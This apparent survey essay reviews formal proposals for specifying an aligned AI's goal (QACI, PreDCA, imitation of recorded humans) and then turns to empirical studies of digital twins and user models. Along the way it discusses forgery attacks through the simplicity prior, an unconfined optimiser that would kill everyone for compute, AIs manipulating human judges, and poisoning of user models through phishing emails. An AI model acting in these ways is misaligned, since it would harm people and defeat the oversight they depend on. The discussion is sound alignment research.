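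Ana's week is over before anyone launches the AI, so the AI cannot flatter her, threaten her or replace her with someone more compliant. It could do all of this to the living judges in Christiano's later proposal. The hypothetical Ana is also never more than a week away from the real one, so the definition requires much less extrapolation than one that relies on a model deliberating for three hundred years without a break.

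People often object that nobody could compute any of this. *The formal goal is a pointer*, a defence from April 2024, replies that the goal only has to point to someone's values, and that a sufficiently capable AI will understand those values anyway. This is a good answer to the objection about computing power, but it doesn't establish that the goal does point to that person's values. The defence accepts that if an AI found that the goal pointed to something else, it would maximise that instead.

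### False matches and forgeries

*QACI: the problem of blob location* describes two ways to find the wrong file, naive and adversarial. (Leake uses "blob" to mean a file whose contents are treated as raw bits.) In a naive mislocation, *f* and *g* happen to work somewhere irrelevant and return garbage. In an adversarial one, somebody has planted a fake file.

Leake hopes that garbage will cancel out in the average, because it favours no action in particular. This table shows how that could work, with invented numbers:

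| Source of the scoring function | Score for a good action | Score for a bad action | Weight if forgeries are rare | Weight if forgeries are common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.1 | 60% | 20% |
| Garbage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| Forgers | 0 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| **Average for the good action** | | | **0.69** | **0.33** |
| **Average for the bad action** | | | **0.31** | **0.67** |

The garbage doesn't change which action wins, but enough of it would make the gap too small for the AI's guesses to detect. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* lists this as a possible failure, along with the worry that details of how Turing machines encode things could dominate the scores. It suggests showing the user two actions in both orders and counting a preference only if it is the same both times. That should remove some of the noise, but the posts give no estimate of how much weight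 the real Ana would start with.

Forgeries are more dangerous, since they all favor the forger. An AI that took over its part of the universe could fill it with signed answers written to suit itself. Counting only the earliest matches and requiring the question to come before the AI are both meant to exclude these forgeries. Both rules are sensible against an attacker who arrives later, but they do less against beings in another, simpler world who fake Ana's entire situation. This is again the problem of manipulation through the simplicity prior.

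Quantum mechanics may make forgery easier. On the many-worlds view, aliens who flip a few billion quantum coins create a branch of the universe for every possible file, including Ana's. That branch would have almost no weight. But if Ana's computer got its noise from a quantum source, the branch containing her file has just as little weight, so the length of the file gives her no advantage over the aliens. Leake leaves this open and asks for someone who understands physics better to check whether aliens could forge any file this way.

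The observations should help, since forgers would have to reproduce them too. Leake also considers replacing the average with Rose, a bargaining rule that is supposed to resist threats, and hopes that the user will work out a good decision theory during the intervals. That hope is circular, because Ana can only work on defences if the definition has already located her.

### What would have happened instead

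The definition also relies on a claim about what would have happened if the file had been different, and philosophers have no agreed theory of such claims. The definition uses *f* and *g* in place of a theory. The formula always gives a definite result, but that result might not be what anyone had in mind.

For example, *g* could insert the new question and also replace Ana with a more obedient person. The test with *f* would not detect this if *f* changed the person back when it took the world-state apart. Only the simplicity and shared-past terms penalize such a *g*, because the extra code makes it longer and a world with a different person has a somewhat different past. Leake added the shared-past term because the test alone left *f* and *g* a lot of freedom, perhaps too much. It is unclear how much freedom remains with the term added.

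Randomness may offer a cleaner way to define the change. *QACI: the problem of blob location* points out that if the question came from quantum noise, inserting another question might just mean finding the branch where the noise came out differently. That branch would be the hypothetical Monday, so *g* would not have to edit anything. The post also suggests that researchers might be able to experiment with locating files to some extent, and a small simulated world would be an obvious place to start. Neither the post nor the later formalization reports such an experiment.

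### An AI that pursues the formula

Even with a perfect definition, QACI needs an AI that will pursue it. That AI should care only about returning an action that scores highly. It has no concern for the world its hardware is in, and Leake writes that if it could, it would kill everyone to get more computing power for its guess. The designers therefore have to confine it so tightly that the action it returns is its only useful influence on the world. Leake describes this as a narrower problem than building an AI that is safe in every respect. It is still unsolved, and Leake would not want anyone to publish a solution, for fear that somebody would use it to build an AI with a worse goal.

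A commenter on the dialogue objected that so many constraints probably mean the AI must be strongly superintelligent before it works. The commenter would prefer a system whose abilities people can increase gradually, just far enough to prevent a catastrophe. One possible reply is that QACI scores actions, not whole worlds, so a weaker AI could do fairly well by returning something modest, such as readable advice. But it would still have to guess what Ana would think of that advice after perhaps hundreds of intervals, and it might guess badly.

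A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer* also worried about mistakes of this kind, and asked what would stop the AI from doing something disastrous before it understood its goal properly. The post's writer thought a trained AI would probably be less overconfident than humans, but was only 60% confident of this and wouldn't stake the universe on it. The writer suggested adding some version of a "do no harm" principle, but didn't say how it would fit into the formula.

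*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) listed QACI among the theoretical agendas that published something that year. It is unclear whether anyone continued the work in 2025 or 2026.

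## Inferring the utility function directly from the recorded person

Christiano's subject and Leake's Ana both have to state a goal, even if only in a hypothetical world. In a forum exchange with Christiano, Kosoy proposed that the AI instead take a description of the person and search for the utility function that makes it most reasonable to call that person an intelligent agent. The person doesn't have to know the function or be able to write it down.

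The description could be a recording of the subject's inputs and outputs, a working copy of the subject's brain, or a combination of the two. Kosoy thought waiting for brain copying would be far too risky, so at least part of the description would have to come from a recording.

### Understanding cooperative aliens

Jessica Taylor, another participant, objected that modelling human imperfections would take a huge amount of work. Kosoy replied with a thought experiment about the Zerg, an alien species with its own values and biases that cooperates fully with anyone who studies it. If thousands of brilliant people worked on the problem for many generations, they would probably come to understand what the Zerg want. If they then did the same for a second and a third species, the work would look a lot like physics, where people infer laws from observations. Solomonoff induction gives a mathematical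 account of that process, so Kosoy expects that there can also be one for inferring values from behaviour.

She also considers the alternative, that only a Zerg could understand Zerg values, even in principle. In that case, presumably no human could understand another human's values even roughly, and few people believe that.

This is a good argument that outsiders can discover values, but a weaker one that anyone can turn the discovery into a formula, which is what the AI needs. The human researchers bring their own sense of what it is to want something, and they can ask the Zerg whether they have understood. They also can't test their conclusions as physicists do, because a wrong law of physics eventually makes a wrong prediction, whereas two accounts of what the Zerg want could predict the same behaviour forever. Taylor made a similar point about the lack of feedback, and concluded that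 the designers would have to solve cognitive science at the first attempt. Kosoy agreed that testing is very hard. She suggested checking how the inferred function ranks some simple, precisely described scenarios, but admitted that it could pass and still go badly wrong elsewhere.

Christiano was willing to assume an AI that was very good at inference. He wanted to know what question Kosoy would ask it, since he didn't think his own behaviour fitted any assignment of values to outcomes. Kosoy answered that the utility function only has to produce good advice. When people notice a bias in their own behaviour, they usually conclude that they did something stupid, not that they have no idea what they want.

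### Deliberation by another route

People often choose things because of a mistake that they would notice if they thought for longer. To deal with this, Kosoy proposes inferring the subject's beliefs along with their values. In her example, a patient can take a conventional pill or a homeopathic one, and starts out 90% sure that homeopathy works. They take the homeopathic pill if they have to choose at once, but with time to think, they realise what a controlled trial in favour of conventional medicine implies and take the conventional pill. If the patient is usually in a hurry, the recording will mostly show them taking homeopathic pills. But a single utility function, which values whichever pill works, explains both choices once the AI allows for the patient's initial beliefs. An AI that maximised this function would give the patient the conventional pill.

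Wei Dai, another participant, asked what Kosoy's method would do if the Zerg thought their values depended on unsolved problems in philosophy. Kosoy answered with an example in which the Zerg hold "rubes" sacred and find "bleggs" abhorrent. They all agree that red cubes are rubes and blue eggs are bleggs, but they argue about blue cubes. If they would eventually conclude that blue cubes are rubes, Kosoy thinks the AI should value blue cubes now. Dai had listed several ways to handle such a case, and Kosoy said her method was closest to running simulated Zerg until they solve the problem, as Christiano's proposal does with a human.

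Long deliberation therefore still matters in Kosoy's version, but the designers no longer have to describe the place where it happens. They instead need a theory of how thinking changes beliefs, and it has to be right even about thinking that the recording never shows. Kosoy also acknowledged that inferring beliefs and values together may lead to overfitting, where each choice is explained by whatever odd belief fits it. She expected the right theory to strike a good balance but had no conclusive argument that it would.

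### Finding the person without a sealed room

In 2022 Kosoy presented a more formal version called PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. It doesn't require a controlled setting. The AI works from its whole picture of the world, and a recording would be one piece of evidence among many. The underlying theory comes from *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, by Kosoy and Alexander Appel. Infra-Bayesian reasoning replaces the single probability distribution of ordinary Bayesian reasoning with a set of distributions. The AI needs this extra kind of uncertainty to reason about what would happen if a program gave a different output.

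PreDCA has four steps.

1. The AI works out which programs the world is running. If a robot would move left when a certain program outputs 0 and right when it outputs 1, then the world is running that program.
2. It looks for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. The person who pressed the start button is one. So is that person's cat, which could have chewed through the power cable.
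3. It classifies the precursors. If a hypothesis about the world includes a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, that world is probably somebody's simulation, and the AI discards the hypothesis. Among the humans, it can pick out the user as the one with the closest causal connection to it.
4. It infers the user's utility function from the program that was running before the AI started, and maximises that function.

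As in Leake's proposal, the AI gains nothing by changing the user after launch. The theory should also weaken the attack that works through the simplicity prior. A physicalist AI looks for its own source code among the running programs, so the honest hypotheses no longer need extra bits to specify the AI's location in the universe. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* claims only that the attackers' hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly likely, which is one reason PreDCA still needs step 3.

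Kosoy had no concrete plan for building the classifier in step 3, and thought it would need knowledge from outside computer science. She also worried about holes in the definition of a precursor. Another concern was that once the AI is confident it has the right person and function, it will defer to that person only as far as the function requires.

### The scoring rule

PreDCA infers values with a formula for the probability that an agent *G* has the utility function *U*:

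Pr[*U*] ∝ 2^(−K(*U*)) ÷ Pr_{π∈ξ}[*U*(⌈*G*⌉, π) ≥ *U*(⌈*G*⌉, *G*\*)].

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and K(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest program for *U*. *G*\* is the policy the agent follows, π is a policy drawn at random from ξ, and ⌈*G*⌉ is the boundary through which the agent receives inputs and acts. The probability on the right is the chance that π would serve *U* at least as well as *G*\* does. A utility function scores well if it is simple and few random policies would serve it as well as the agent's policy does.

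Suppose the terminal shows the subject three trays in turn, each with ten pieces of fruit, and the subject takes the only red piece from each. One candidate function counts red pieces. Someone choosing at random would match the subject once in 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 tries. Another candidate requires only that the first piece be large. Half the pieces on the first tray are large, so random choices satisfy it half the time. Say that the red function takes 5 more bits to write down than the other one.

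| Candidate function | Random policies that do as well | Factor for fit | Factor for extra length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants red pieces | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1/32 | 31.25 |
| Wants a large first piece | 1 in 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The rule favours the red function by 31.25 to 2, or about 16 to 1.

The length penalty is meant to stop a utility function from simply listing what the subject did. Without it, even an object such as a table would count as an extremely capable agent, because a utility function could define the goal as being exactly that table.

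Kosoy also uses these quantities to measure how much a program resembles an agent. She defines

g(*G*|*U*) = −log Pr_{π∈ξ}[*U*(⌈*G*⌉, π) ≥ *U*(⌈*G*⌉, *G*\*)],

and the measure is g(*G*|*U*) − K(*U*). With logarithms to base 2, the red function's g is about 10 bits and the other function's is 1 bit. Infinitely many programs could produce the behaviour of any one precursor, and PreDCA picks the program that scores highest on this measure. Christiano's definition would pick the shortest.

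The formula also gives little weight to the idea that the subject hates red fruit and gets every choice wrong, because every random policy would do at least as well by that utility function. Kosoy thus gets around the theorem that behaviour alone does not determine values by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

That is reasonable for choosing fruit, but not for the patient with the two pills. Suppose the patient makes ten rushed choices and takes the homeopathic pill in nine of them. Someone choosing by coin flip would take at least nine homeopathic pills about once in 93 tries, and at least one conventional pill 1,023 times in 1,024. If both utility functions are equally long, the rule therefore favors "likes homeopathic pills" over "likes conventional pills" by 93 to 1. To get the sensible answer, the AI has to score the choices against what the patient believed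 at the time, which brings back the risk of overfitting.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

A longer recording can make the inference worse. One reader of PreDCA suggested that if all sequences of actions are equally likely under ξ, and the subject takes enough actions, the inferred utility function might be "act exactly as a copy of this brain would".

A simpler version of the problem needs far less data. If the subject answers yes-or-no questions and gets what they want nine times in ten, each answer adds about 0.53 bits to the score of the correct function, because many random sequences contain no more mistakes than the subject's. A function that also rewards the mistakes gains one bit per answer, because only one sequence fully satisfies it, but it needs extra code to specify the mistakes. If they follow a rule that takes 200 bits to write down, such as a tendency to choose badly when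 tired, this function scores higher than the correct one after about 430 answers. The AI would then treat the subject's bad choices when tired as what the subject wants.

Random mistakes do not cause this harm, because a utility function that rewards them has to list each one separately, which takes as many bits as it saves. But many human biases follow a pattern, so they can cause it.

The designers could choose a ξ that favours policies with short programs. The subject's biased policy would then be a fairly likely draw from ξ, and the utility function that rewards the subject's mistakes would lose most of its advantage. But a short program that pursues the correct utility function would also be a likely draw, so the evidence for that function would shrink too.

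Kosoy suspects that an imperfect agent's utility function is somewhat ambiguous, and that designers could probably settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or with a cautious rule. An arbitrary choice is safe only if the remaining candidate utility functions agree about the worlds a very capable AI could create. The subject's choices between pills or between pieces of fruit don't show that the candidates agree about those worlds.

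Even a perfect agent's behaviour would not fully determine its utility function. By 2023 Kosoy had renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation, as she explains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. A reader there asked whether someone could alter a utility function slightly, far from anything the agent does, and leave the agent's behaviour optimal. Kosoy agreed that this refuted one of her conjectures as she had stated it. For example, one could make the function zero after an action that the agent never takes and leave it unchanged everywhere else. An exception like this takes extra code, so the scoring rule would usually give the altered function less weight. But a powerful AI would have many options that the subject never had, and the inferred function would have to be right about those too.

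### No outcome worse than nothing

The theory behind PreDCA, described in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, requires an agent's utility function to obey a monotonicity principle, which roughly means that running more computations never makes a universe worse. Kosoy illustrates this with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Having both experiences must be at least as good as having either one, and having neither must be the worst case. So no outcome can be worse than death for a selfish agent, or worse than the destruction of everything it cares about for any other agent.

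Most people can easily imagine something worse than death. If a subject says they would rather die than spend a century in agony, no utility function that obeys the principle can represent this preference, so the AI would have to treat it as an error.

Kosoy and Appel suggest several responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, something may be wrong with the mathematics, an agent may never be certain that death is the end, or perhaps people should just accept the odd conclusion. They also argue that the practical damage might be small, since an AI that can choose only between the end of everything and something worse has probably already failed. They mention one other dangerous case, in which the AI creates several disconnected worlds and some of them are terrible, but they see little reason for an AI to do this. In a review about a year later, Kosoy still considered the principle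 the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knew of required accepting something strange.

Computational superimitation (COSI) is a later form of the approach. Kosoy has said that she and her research group, CORAL, hope to build a superintelligent AI based on COSI or a successor to it. She would do so only if the theory were much more developed, researchers had tested its assumptions on scaled-down models, and rival projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.

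### Which goals a machine can pursue

Kosoy's main argument for inference in her exchange with Christiano was about computational feasibility. The AI in Christiano's proposal would have to estimate its utility function, and Kosoy argued that this is feasible only for functions with a certain structure. Roughly, a trainer has to be able to generate questions together with their answers. This can be possible even when the questions are hard to answer. For example, nobody knows a fast way to factor a very large number on an ordinary computer, but anyone can multiply two large primes to create a factoring problem whose answer they already know.

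Her own method seemed to work as follows. A trainer picks a utility function at random, builds an artificial agent that pursues it in an artificial world, and records what the agent does. The AI studies the recording and tries to work out the function, which the trainer already knows. After enough practice, the AI gets the recording of a human.

Christiano pointed out that the AI has to choose actions as well as predict utilities, so the trainer must be able to grade any action it proposes. Kosoy agreed and strengthened her requirement. She thought her method would still meet it, because the trainer knows the artificial agent's utility function and can use it to grade the action. Christiano replied that people can know a function completely and still have no practical way to evaluate it. For example, if someone strongly dislikes text that contains a secret message, and the message is hidden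 well, the trainer can't tell whether a given page deserves a bad grade.

Kosoy adopted the working hypothesis that agents have only utility functions that a trainer can grade. This may be too convenient, since many people would care whether the painting on their wall was a forgery even if no expert could ever tell.

Kosoy's argument against Christiano's kind of goal also has a limit. He noted that people can pursue abstract goals they cannot evaluate while remaining perfectly good at staying alive and gathering resources. Kosoy thought they could do this only in special cases. For instance, mathematicians' hunches are calibrated on statements with short proofs or disproofs, and she expected them to do very poorly on arbitrary statements. Christiano answered that the AI needs to perform near-optimally only on the shorter-term tasks, and that its best effort is good enough for the final goal.

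Kosoy's argument is strong when applied to an AI that learns its goal from graded examples, but it does not rule out an AI that understands a definition and acts on its best guess about what it implies. PreDCA itself seems to need such an AI, since its formula is a definition whose implications the AI would have to estimate.

### Practice cases that look human

Christiano also doubted that trainers could build suitable artificial agents. He argued that a human would resemble the practice cases only if the agents and their worlds were as sophisticated as people in the real world. He suspected that the alignment problem would become urgent before anyone could simulate something even vaguely human-like, because such a simulation would itself be a powerful AI.

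Kosoy replied that the practice agents only need to be as complex as the AI's own mental model of people, which would be much simpler than a brain. Christiano thought they would need to be more complex than that. An AI that can't solve Sudoku puzzles might still notice that people can, because checking a completed grid is much easier than completing one. Practice agents that couldn't solve Sudoku would then seem unlike people to the AI. The same applies to every ability that is easier to check than to have, so the trainer would need to reproduce most human abilities.

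Kosoy suggested giving the practice agents the answers. The trainer can make a puzzle by erasing some of the numbers from a completed grid, then show the agent what was erased. Christiano accepted that this works for some problems, but apparently not for random satisfiability puzzles, in which the solver has to find true-or-false values that meet a long list of conditions. Puzzles that a trainer builds around a known answer look different from random ones. Kosoy objected that some random puzzles have no solution, so an observer can't always tell whether the solver failed or the puzzle was impossible. Christiano proposed using large batches. If each puzzle independently has a two-thirds chance of being solvable, the chance that a batch of 1,000 contains fewer than 500 solvable ones is below one in 10²⁴, so the observer can ask for 500 solutions.

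Christiano's objection is persuasive if the AI has to learn utility inference from examples and can't apply what it learns from simpler agents to people. Kosoy thought that if an AI could learn to predict people unlike its practice cases, it could plausibly learn to infer their values too. But the AI can correct a bad prediction by comparing it with what happens, while the recording contains nothing it could use to correct a bad inference about values.

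Language models have made human-like practice cases easier to produce, but they are themselves powerful AIs, as Christiano expected. The trainer would also need to know each imitated person's utility function. A trainer could tell a language model to play someone with particular preferences, but the AI would then learn how language models portray such people, which may not be how real people behave.

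Christiano saw a closely related difficulty in training a system to imitate a person, since the AI must also be unable to tell the imitation from a human. But when training an imitator, the recorded person supplies the correct answers, and nobody has to know their utility function.

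## Predicting the recorded person without inferring values

Imitation doesn't require inferring the subject's values, the step in Kosoy's method that can't be checked against the recording. If the subject is a decent person who wouldn't seize power given the chance, an accurate imitation wouldn't either.

In 2019 Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, asked whether predicting people's actions without inferring their values might be enough. He imagined a household of people who take turns doing ordinary jobs at a computer while a machine records what they see and do. A system learns from the recording to produce each action with roughly the same probability as the people would. Cohen's example jobs included writing code, earning money and managing other imitations. He also listed hacking and phishing, because he hoped that enough imitations could stop anyone from launching a dangerous AI.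 The data could come from many households, each with its own number, and the operators would enter a number to choose which household to imitate. The system could then learn how people generally behave from all the households and still act like one of them.

Cohen's main argument is that small errors are less dangerous in an imitation than in a goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed how badly things can go when a machine optimises a goal that leaves out one thing people care about, whereas a slightly wrong imitation is more like a slightly different person. Cohen points out that modelling a human as completely indifferent to human life would be an extreme error, much larger than the ones a decent predictor makes. He also thinks people pursue their goals lazily and with common sense, so an imitation that gained power would be unlikely to push any goal to its limit. These arguments are fairly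 convincing for values that show up in everyday conduct, but less reassuring about what the subject would do with power they have never had, since the recording contains no examples of that.

### Asking the subject when the model is unsure

In Cohen's formal version, the subject remains available to choose actions. The system keeps a large collection of programs, each a candidate model of the subject, and gives each one a weight. Before every action, it calculates how much it expects to learn about which model is right if it watches the subject choose. If that amount is above a threshold ε, the subject chooses and the system updates the weights. Otherwise, the system acts by itself.

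Suppose two models have equal weight. If both are 90% sure that the subject will say yes to a familiar question, the reply can't distinguish them, so the system answers the question itself. On an unfamiliar question, one model might give yes a 90% chance and the other 10%. The reply would then provide 0.53 bits of information on average about which model is right, so the system lets the subject answer.

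In general,

expected information = *w*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*D*₂ + …,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of model *i* and *D*ᵢ measures, in bits, how far the system's combined prediction is from that model's own. No term is negative, so the true model's term can't exceed the total. Whenever the system acts alone, the true model's *D* is therefore at most ε divided by the true model's weight. If ε is 0.001 bits and the true model has half the weight, the combined prediction is within 0.002 bits of the truth. If it has only 1% of the weight, the limit is 0.1 bits, and if none of the programs is a true model, there is no limit at all.

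This helps with choosing between models that fit the recording equally well but differ elsewhere, a problem that Christiano's definition left to the simplicity prior. Cohen's system compares its models' predictions for the situation it faces and asks the subject when they disagree. A malign program that matched the recording perfectly would also trigger this check when it first departed from the true model, as long as the true model still had a fair share of the weight. Cohen's system can ask because, unlike Christiano's definition, it only has to know what the subject would do in situations where the subject is around to answer.

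However, an imitation may work much faster than a person, so the people on call can't read everything it has seen. For this reason, Cohen gave up one of his examples, an imitation that learns a new skill from a textbook. He thought people could still do the jobs in his other examples well after reviewing only the last hundred or so actions.

A commenter also pointed out that the system doesn't update its weights when it acts alone, so it might answer one question using a model in which the weather is good and the next using a model in which it's bad. Cohen agreed and suggested that the system pick one model and keep using it until the subject next takes over. Answers from before and after the takeover could still contradict each other.

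The commenter also asked what an imitation would say about a childhood that never came up in the training data. Presumably it would invent something plausible, but it might later notice a contradiction and behave like a person who discovers that their memories are false. Cohen didn't know how the system would invent the memories, but he considered such cases minor compared with the usual dangers of AI if the recorded people were well adjusted.

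### What an imitation could achieve

Imitating a person is a much slower way to become good at most things than pursuing a goal directly. In phishing, for example, an attacker writes a message to trick a particular person. An AI with a goal can model the victim and try out messages on that model. An imitator has to model how the recorded person models the victim, and even a perfect imitator would reproduce that person's poor guesses. The commenter added that an imitator spends effort on things that don't matter for the job, such as which pictures remind the recorded person of a holiday. Cohen expected a good predictor to make most of its remaining errors on quirks like these, where errors do little harm.

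Cohen accepted that an AI with a goal would be stronger, but argued that it would have to predict how people reason and what makes them suspicious before it could take over the world. By then, he thought, a careful team with more computing power could already have working imitations. The commenter doubted the first step, since an AI might find a way to kill everyone without modelling anyone very well. Reckless developers could also earn money with AIs that do jobs requiring little knowledge of people, and then buy more computers. The commenter's argument is stronger. Chess and some other useful skills take far less intelligence and data to master directly than by imitating a human, as Cohen himself agreed in the case of chess.

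It is also unclear how many imitations would be needed. Cohen got his figure of seven billion by assigning one imitation to watch each person on Earth. He thought one might watch ten people, and that a thousand imitations could perhaps be enough, but he wasn't ready to defend a number that low. He expected the people in charge to control the imitations with rewards and punishments. The commenter worried that this much power would corrupt the people who held it, and that a rival might start a war before they gained it.

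A second computer in the household could make the imitations more capable. It would run a predictor trained on other data, which both the people and their imitations could consult. Cohen was happy with this addition. It would make up for some of the subject's ignorance, but not for bad judgement about what to ask.

### Recording people at their screens

Most recent work on imitating individuals has more ordinary aims. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2026) proposes replacing the usual chatbot assistant with a language model that emulates the user's personality, values and preferences. Anyone who hires help faces the principal-agent problem, which is that the helper may want something different from what they want. Gwern argues that an emulation of the user "weakly solves" this problem by making the helper as similar to the user as possible.

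Most people haven't published enough writing for a model to learn from. *Screencasts could be scalable data + evals for single-user emulation (Guardian Angels)* therefore describes its author's plan to record their own computer for a year. The app captures the screen and a webcam four times a second, along with every input. A year of recordings should take up less than 10 terabytes and cost under $150 to store. The recordings would provide training data for a model of the author and a way to test it. For example, the model might have to pick which of ten posts from an old Twitter session the author clicked, or predict which sections of a technical paper they read. At the time of writing, the author had about eight hours of recordings and no benchmark.

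*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that turns such data into plain-English statements about the user. Each statement has a confidence from 1 to 10 and a rating for how quickly it will go out of date. In the paper's running example, the program records with confidence 6 that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing. After the user sends recipes to a colleague during a meeting, it outputs with confidence 10 that ice cream recipes regularly distract this person.

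Eighteen people fed the program their last 200 emails, and each judged ten of its statements. They rated 76% as accurate, including every statement with confidence 10. Two simpler versions of the program reached 74% and 73%, so finding and revising old statements didn't noticeably improve accuracy, although people preferred the full version's statements when they compared them.

Shaikh and colleagues also checked the confidence ratings with a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with true statements counted as 1 and false ones as 0. Lower is better. The full program scored 0.17, only slightly better than the 0.18 it would have scored by attaching 76% confidence to every statement, partly because it was too cautious about true statements. A second test, in which the program watched five people's screens for five days, gave similar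 results.

One participant's program inferred their interests from a phishing email and was confident but completely wrong. It had treated an email the participant received as evidence about the participant. Attackers could exploit this mistake, since anyone who can email a person can influence the model of that person. Another program inferred from its user's occasional food deliveries that the user valued convenience and would pay for it. This may well be true, but imitation was supposed to avoid inferring values from habits.

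True statements about a person don't necessarily predict what they will do next. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) tested prediction directly in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*. They used screenshots from the phones of 20 people over four weeks in March and April 2021, about 1,800 hours of screen time in total. A language model turned the screenshots into some 360,000 short descriptions of actions. The researchers then trained a separate predictor, LongNAP, for each person on the first two weeks of that person's data, tuned it on the third and tested it on the fourth.

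LongNAP predicts a person's next eight actions from the previous 16, which cover about four minutes of phone use. It first writes a note on what the person seems to be doing and uses it to search its earlier notes about them. It then uses the notes it finds to make its prediction. In one illustration, a researcher opens critical reviews of a paper. LongNAP finds notes that the researcher procrastinates over writing and delegates work on Slack, and predicts that they will message their co-authors.

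Another language model scored each prediction from 0 to 1 for similarity to what the person did. LongNAP averaged 0.38. The best alternative, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with relevant examples from the person's past, averaged 0.27. The small model underlying LongNAP scored 0.21 after ordinary training on the same person's actions, and 0.18 when the researchers just showed it the person's latest actions and asked what would come next. LongNAP's scores for individuals ranged from 0.30 to 0.46, so some people are a good deal more predictable than others. Recording the particular person clearly helps, since a version trained on ten people and tested on five new ones beat Gemini by only 13%, compared with 39% for the individual versions.

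A score of 0.5 means roughly that the predicted actions were right but some details or the order were wrong. LongNAP reached that score 17% of the time with one guess, 26% when it was most confident, and 36% with the best of 20 guesses. This is a respectable result given that a person can do thousands of things with a phone, although with one guess about five in six predictions scored below 0.5.

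The scores are rough. Shaikh and colleagues trained LongNAP to score well with the same kind of judge that later graded it, although two of them also compared predictions by hand and preferred LongNAP's in 79% of the comparisons that included it. The descriptions of what people did also contain errors. In a separate check on computer sessions, descriptions made without clicks and keystrokes scored 0.60 against descriptions written by humans, and the phone data lacked clicks and keystrokes too. Even a perfect predictor might therefore have lost points. LongNAP's underlying model is also small by current standards, so 17% probably isn't the limit.

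### Dividing by a person's own consistency

Other researchers start from what people say about themselves. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their life stories and their views on society. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer questions as that person would. The participants also answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

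On the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, participants repeated their own answers only 79.5% of the time. A model should not be expected to match people better than they match themselves, so researchers often divide the model's accuracy by the person's consistency. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), this ratio in the original experiment was about 85% with the interviews and about 70% with demographic facts alone.

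Park and colleagues have since rerun the experiment with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and added a version that also sees the person's answers to other survey questions. The second column below divides the new figures by 79.5%. The third shows how far each result lies between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer for everyone and the accuracy with which people match their own answers.

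| Basis for the answers | Raw accuracy | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Someone who knows nothing about the subject can get 75% by always giving the popular answer, so the 92% figure makes the copy look closer to perfect than it is. The third column is a better guide to how much the model has learned about this particular person. Covering two thirds of the distance from 75% to 100% is still impressive for a couple of hours of talking and some surveys.

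Most of the benefit comes from a fairly small amount of material. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The answer appears outright in the interviews for about one question in ten and can be inferred from them for about four in ten. For instance, a full-time student probably doesn't have a workplace supervisor. The small drop in accuracy slightly weakens the case for expecting a much longer recording to produce a much better imitation, at least if the extra hours contain similar material.

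The interviews didn't improve predictions of behaviour involving real money. Participants played five economic games, such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, models with only demographic facts missed people's choices by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.28 for models with the interviews and 0.29 for models with both interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28. When the participants played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21 on average. These games are closer than a survey to what an imitator would have to do, because the subject has to act and give something up. People's descriptions of themselves may be a poor guide to what they do when it costs them money.

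### The same people on new questions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and reactions to classic psychology experiments. Answering took each person nearly two and a half hours over several weeks. Part of a person's answers can be used to build a digital twin, a language model instructed to answer as that person. When participants answered questions a second time, they reproduced their earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy.

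*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, reports that the first twins built from this data were 72% accurate, which is 88% of the participants' own accuracy. The team then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics such as hiring by algorithm, luxury goods and sharing news, and asked their twins the same questions.

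The team measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. If a person picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin picks 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 0.83. The team also calculated a correlation for each question, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers.

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
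|---|---|---|
| None, answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, answers from the language model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Using hundreds of answers improved accuracy by 0.002 compared with using a short list of facts such as age, sex and income, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The correlation did improve, but at 0.20, the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best version they found reached a correlation of 0.23.

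The 85% and the 0.20 measure different things. Most of a high accuracy score can come from knowledge that applies to everyone. The same is true of some correlations. Earlier results from Park and colleagues included a much higher correlation than 0.20, but Peng and colleagues point out that it compared different answers by the same person, whereas theirs compares different people's answers to the same question. In this invented example, a model gives identical answers for Ben and Chloe on a scale from 1 to 7:

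| Statement | Ben | Chloe | Model, for either of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty matters | 7 | 6 | 6 |
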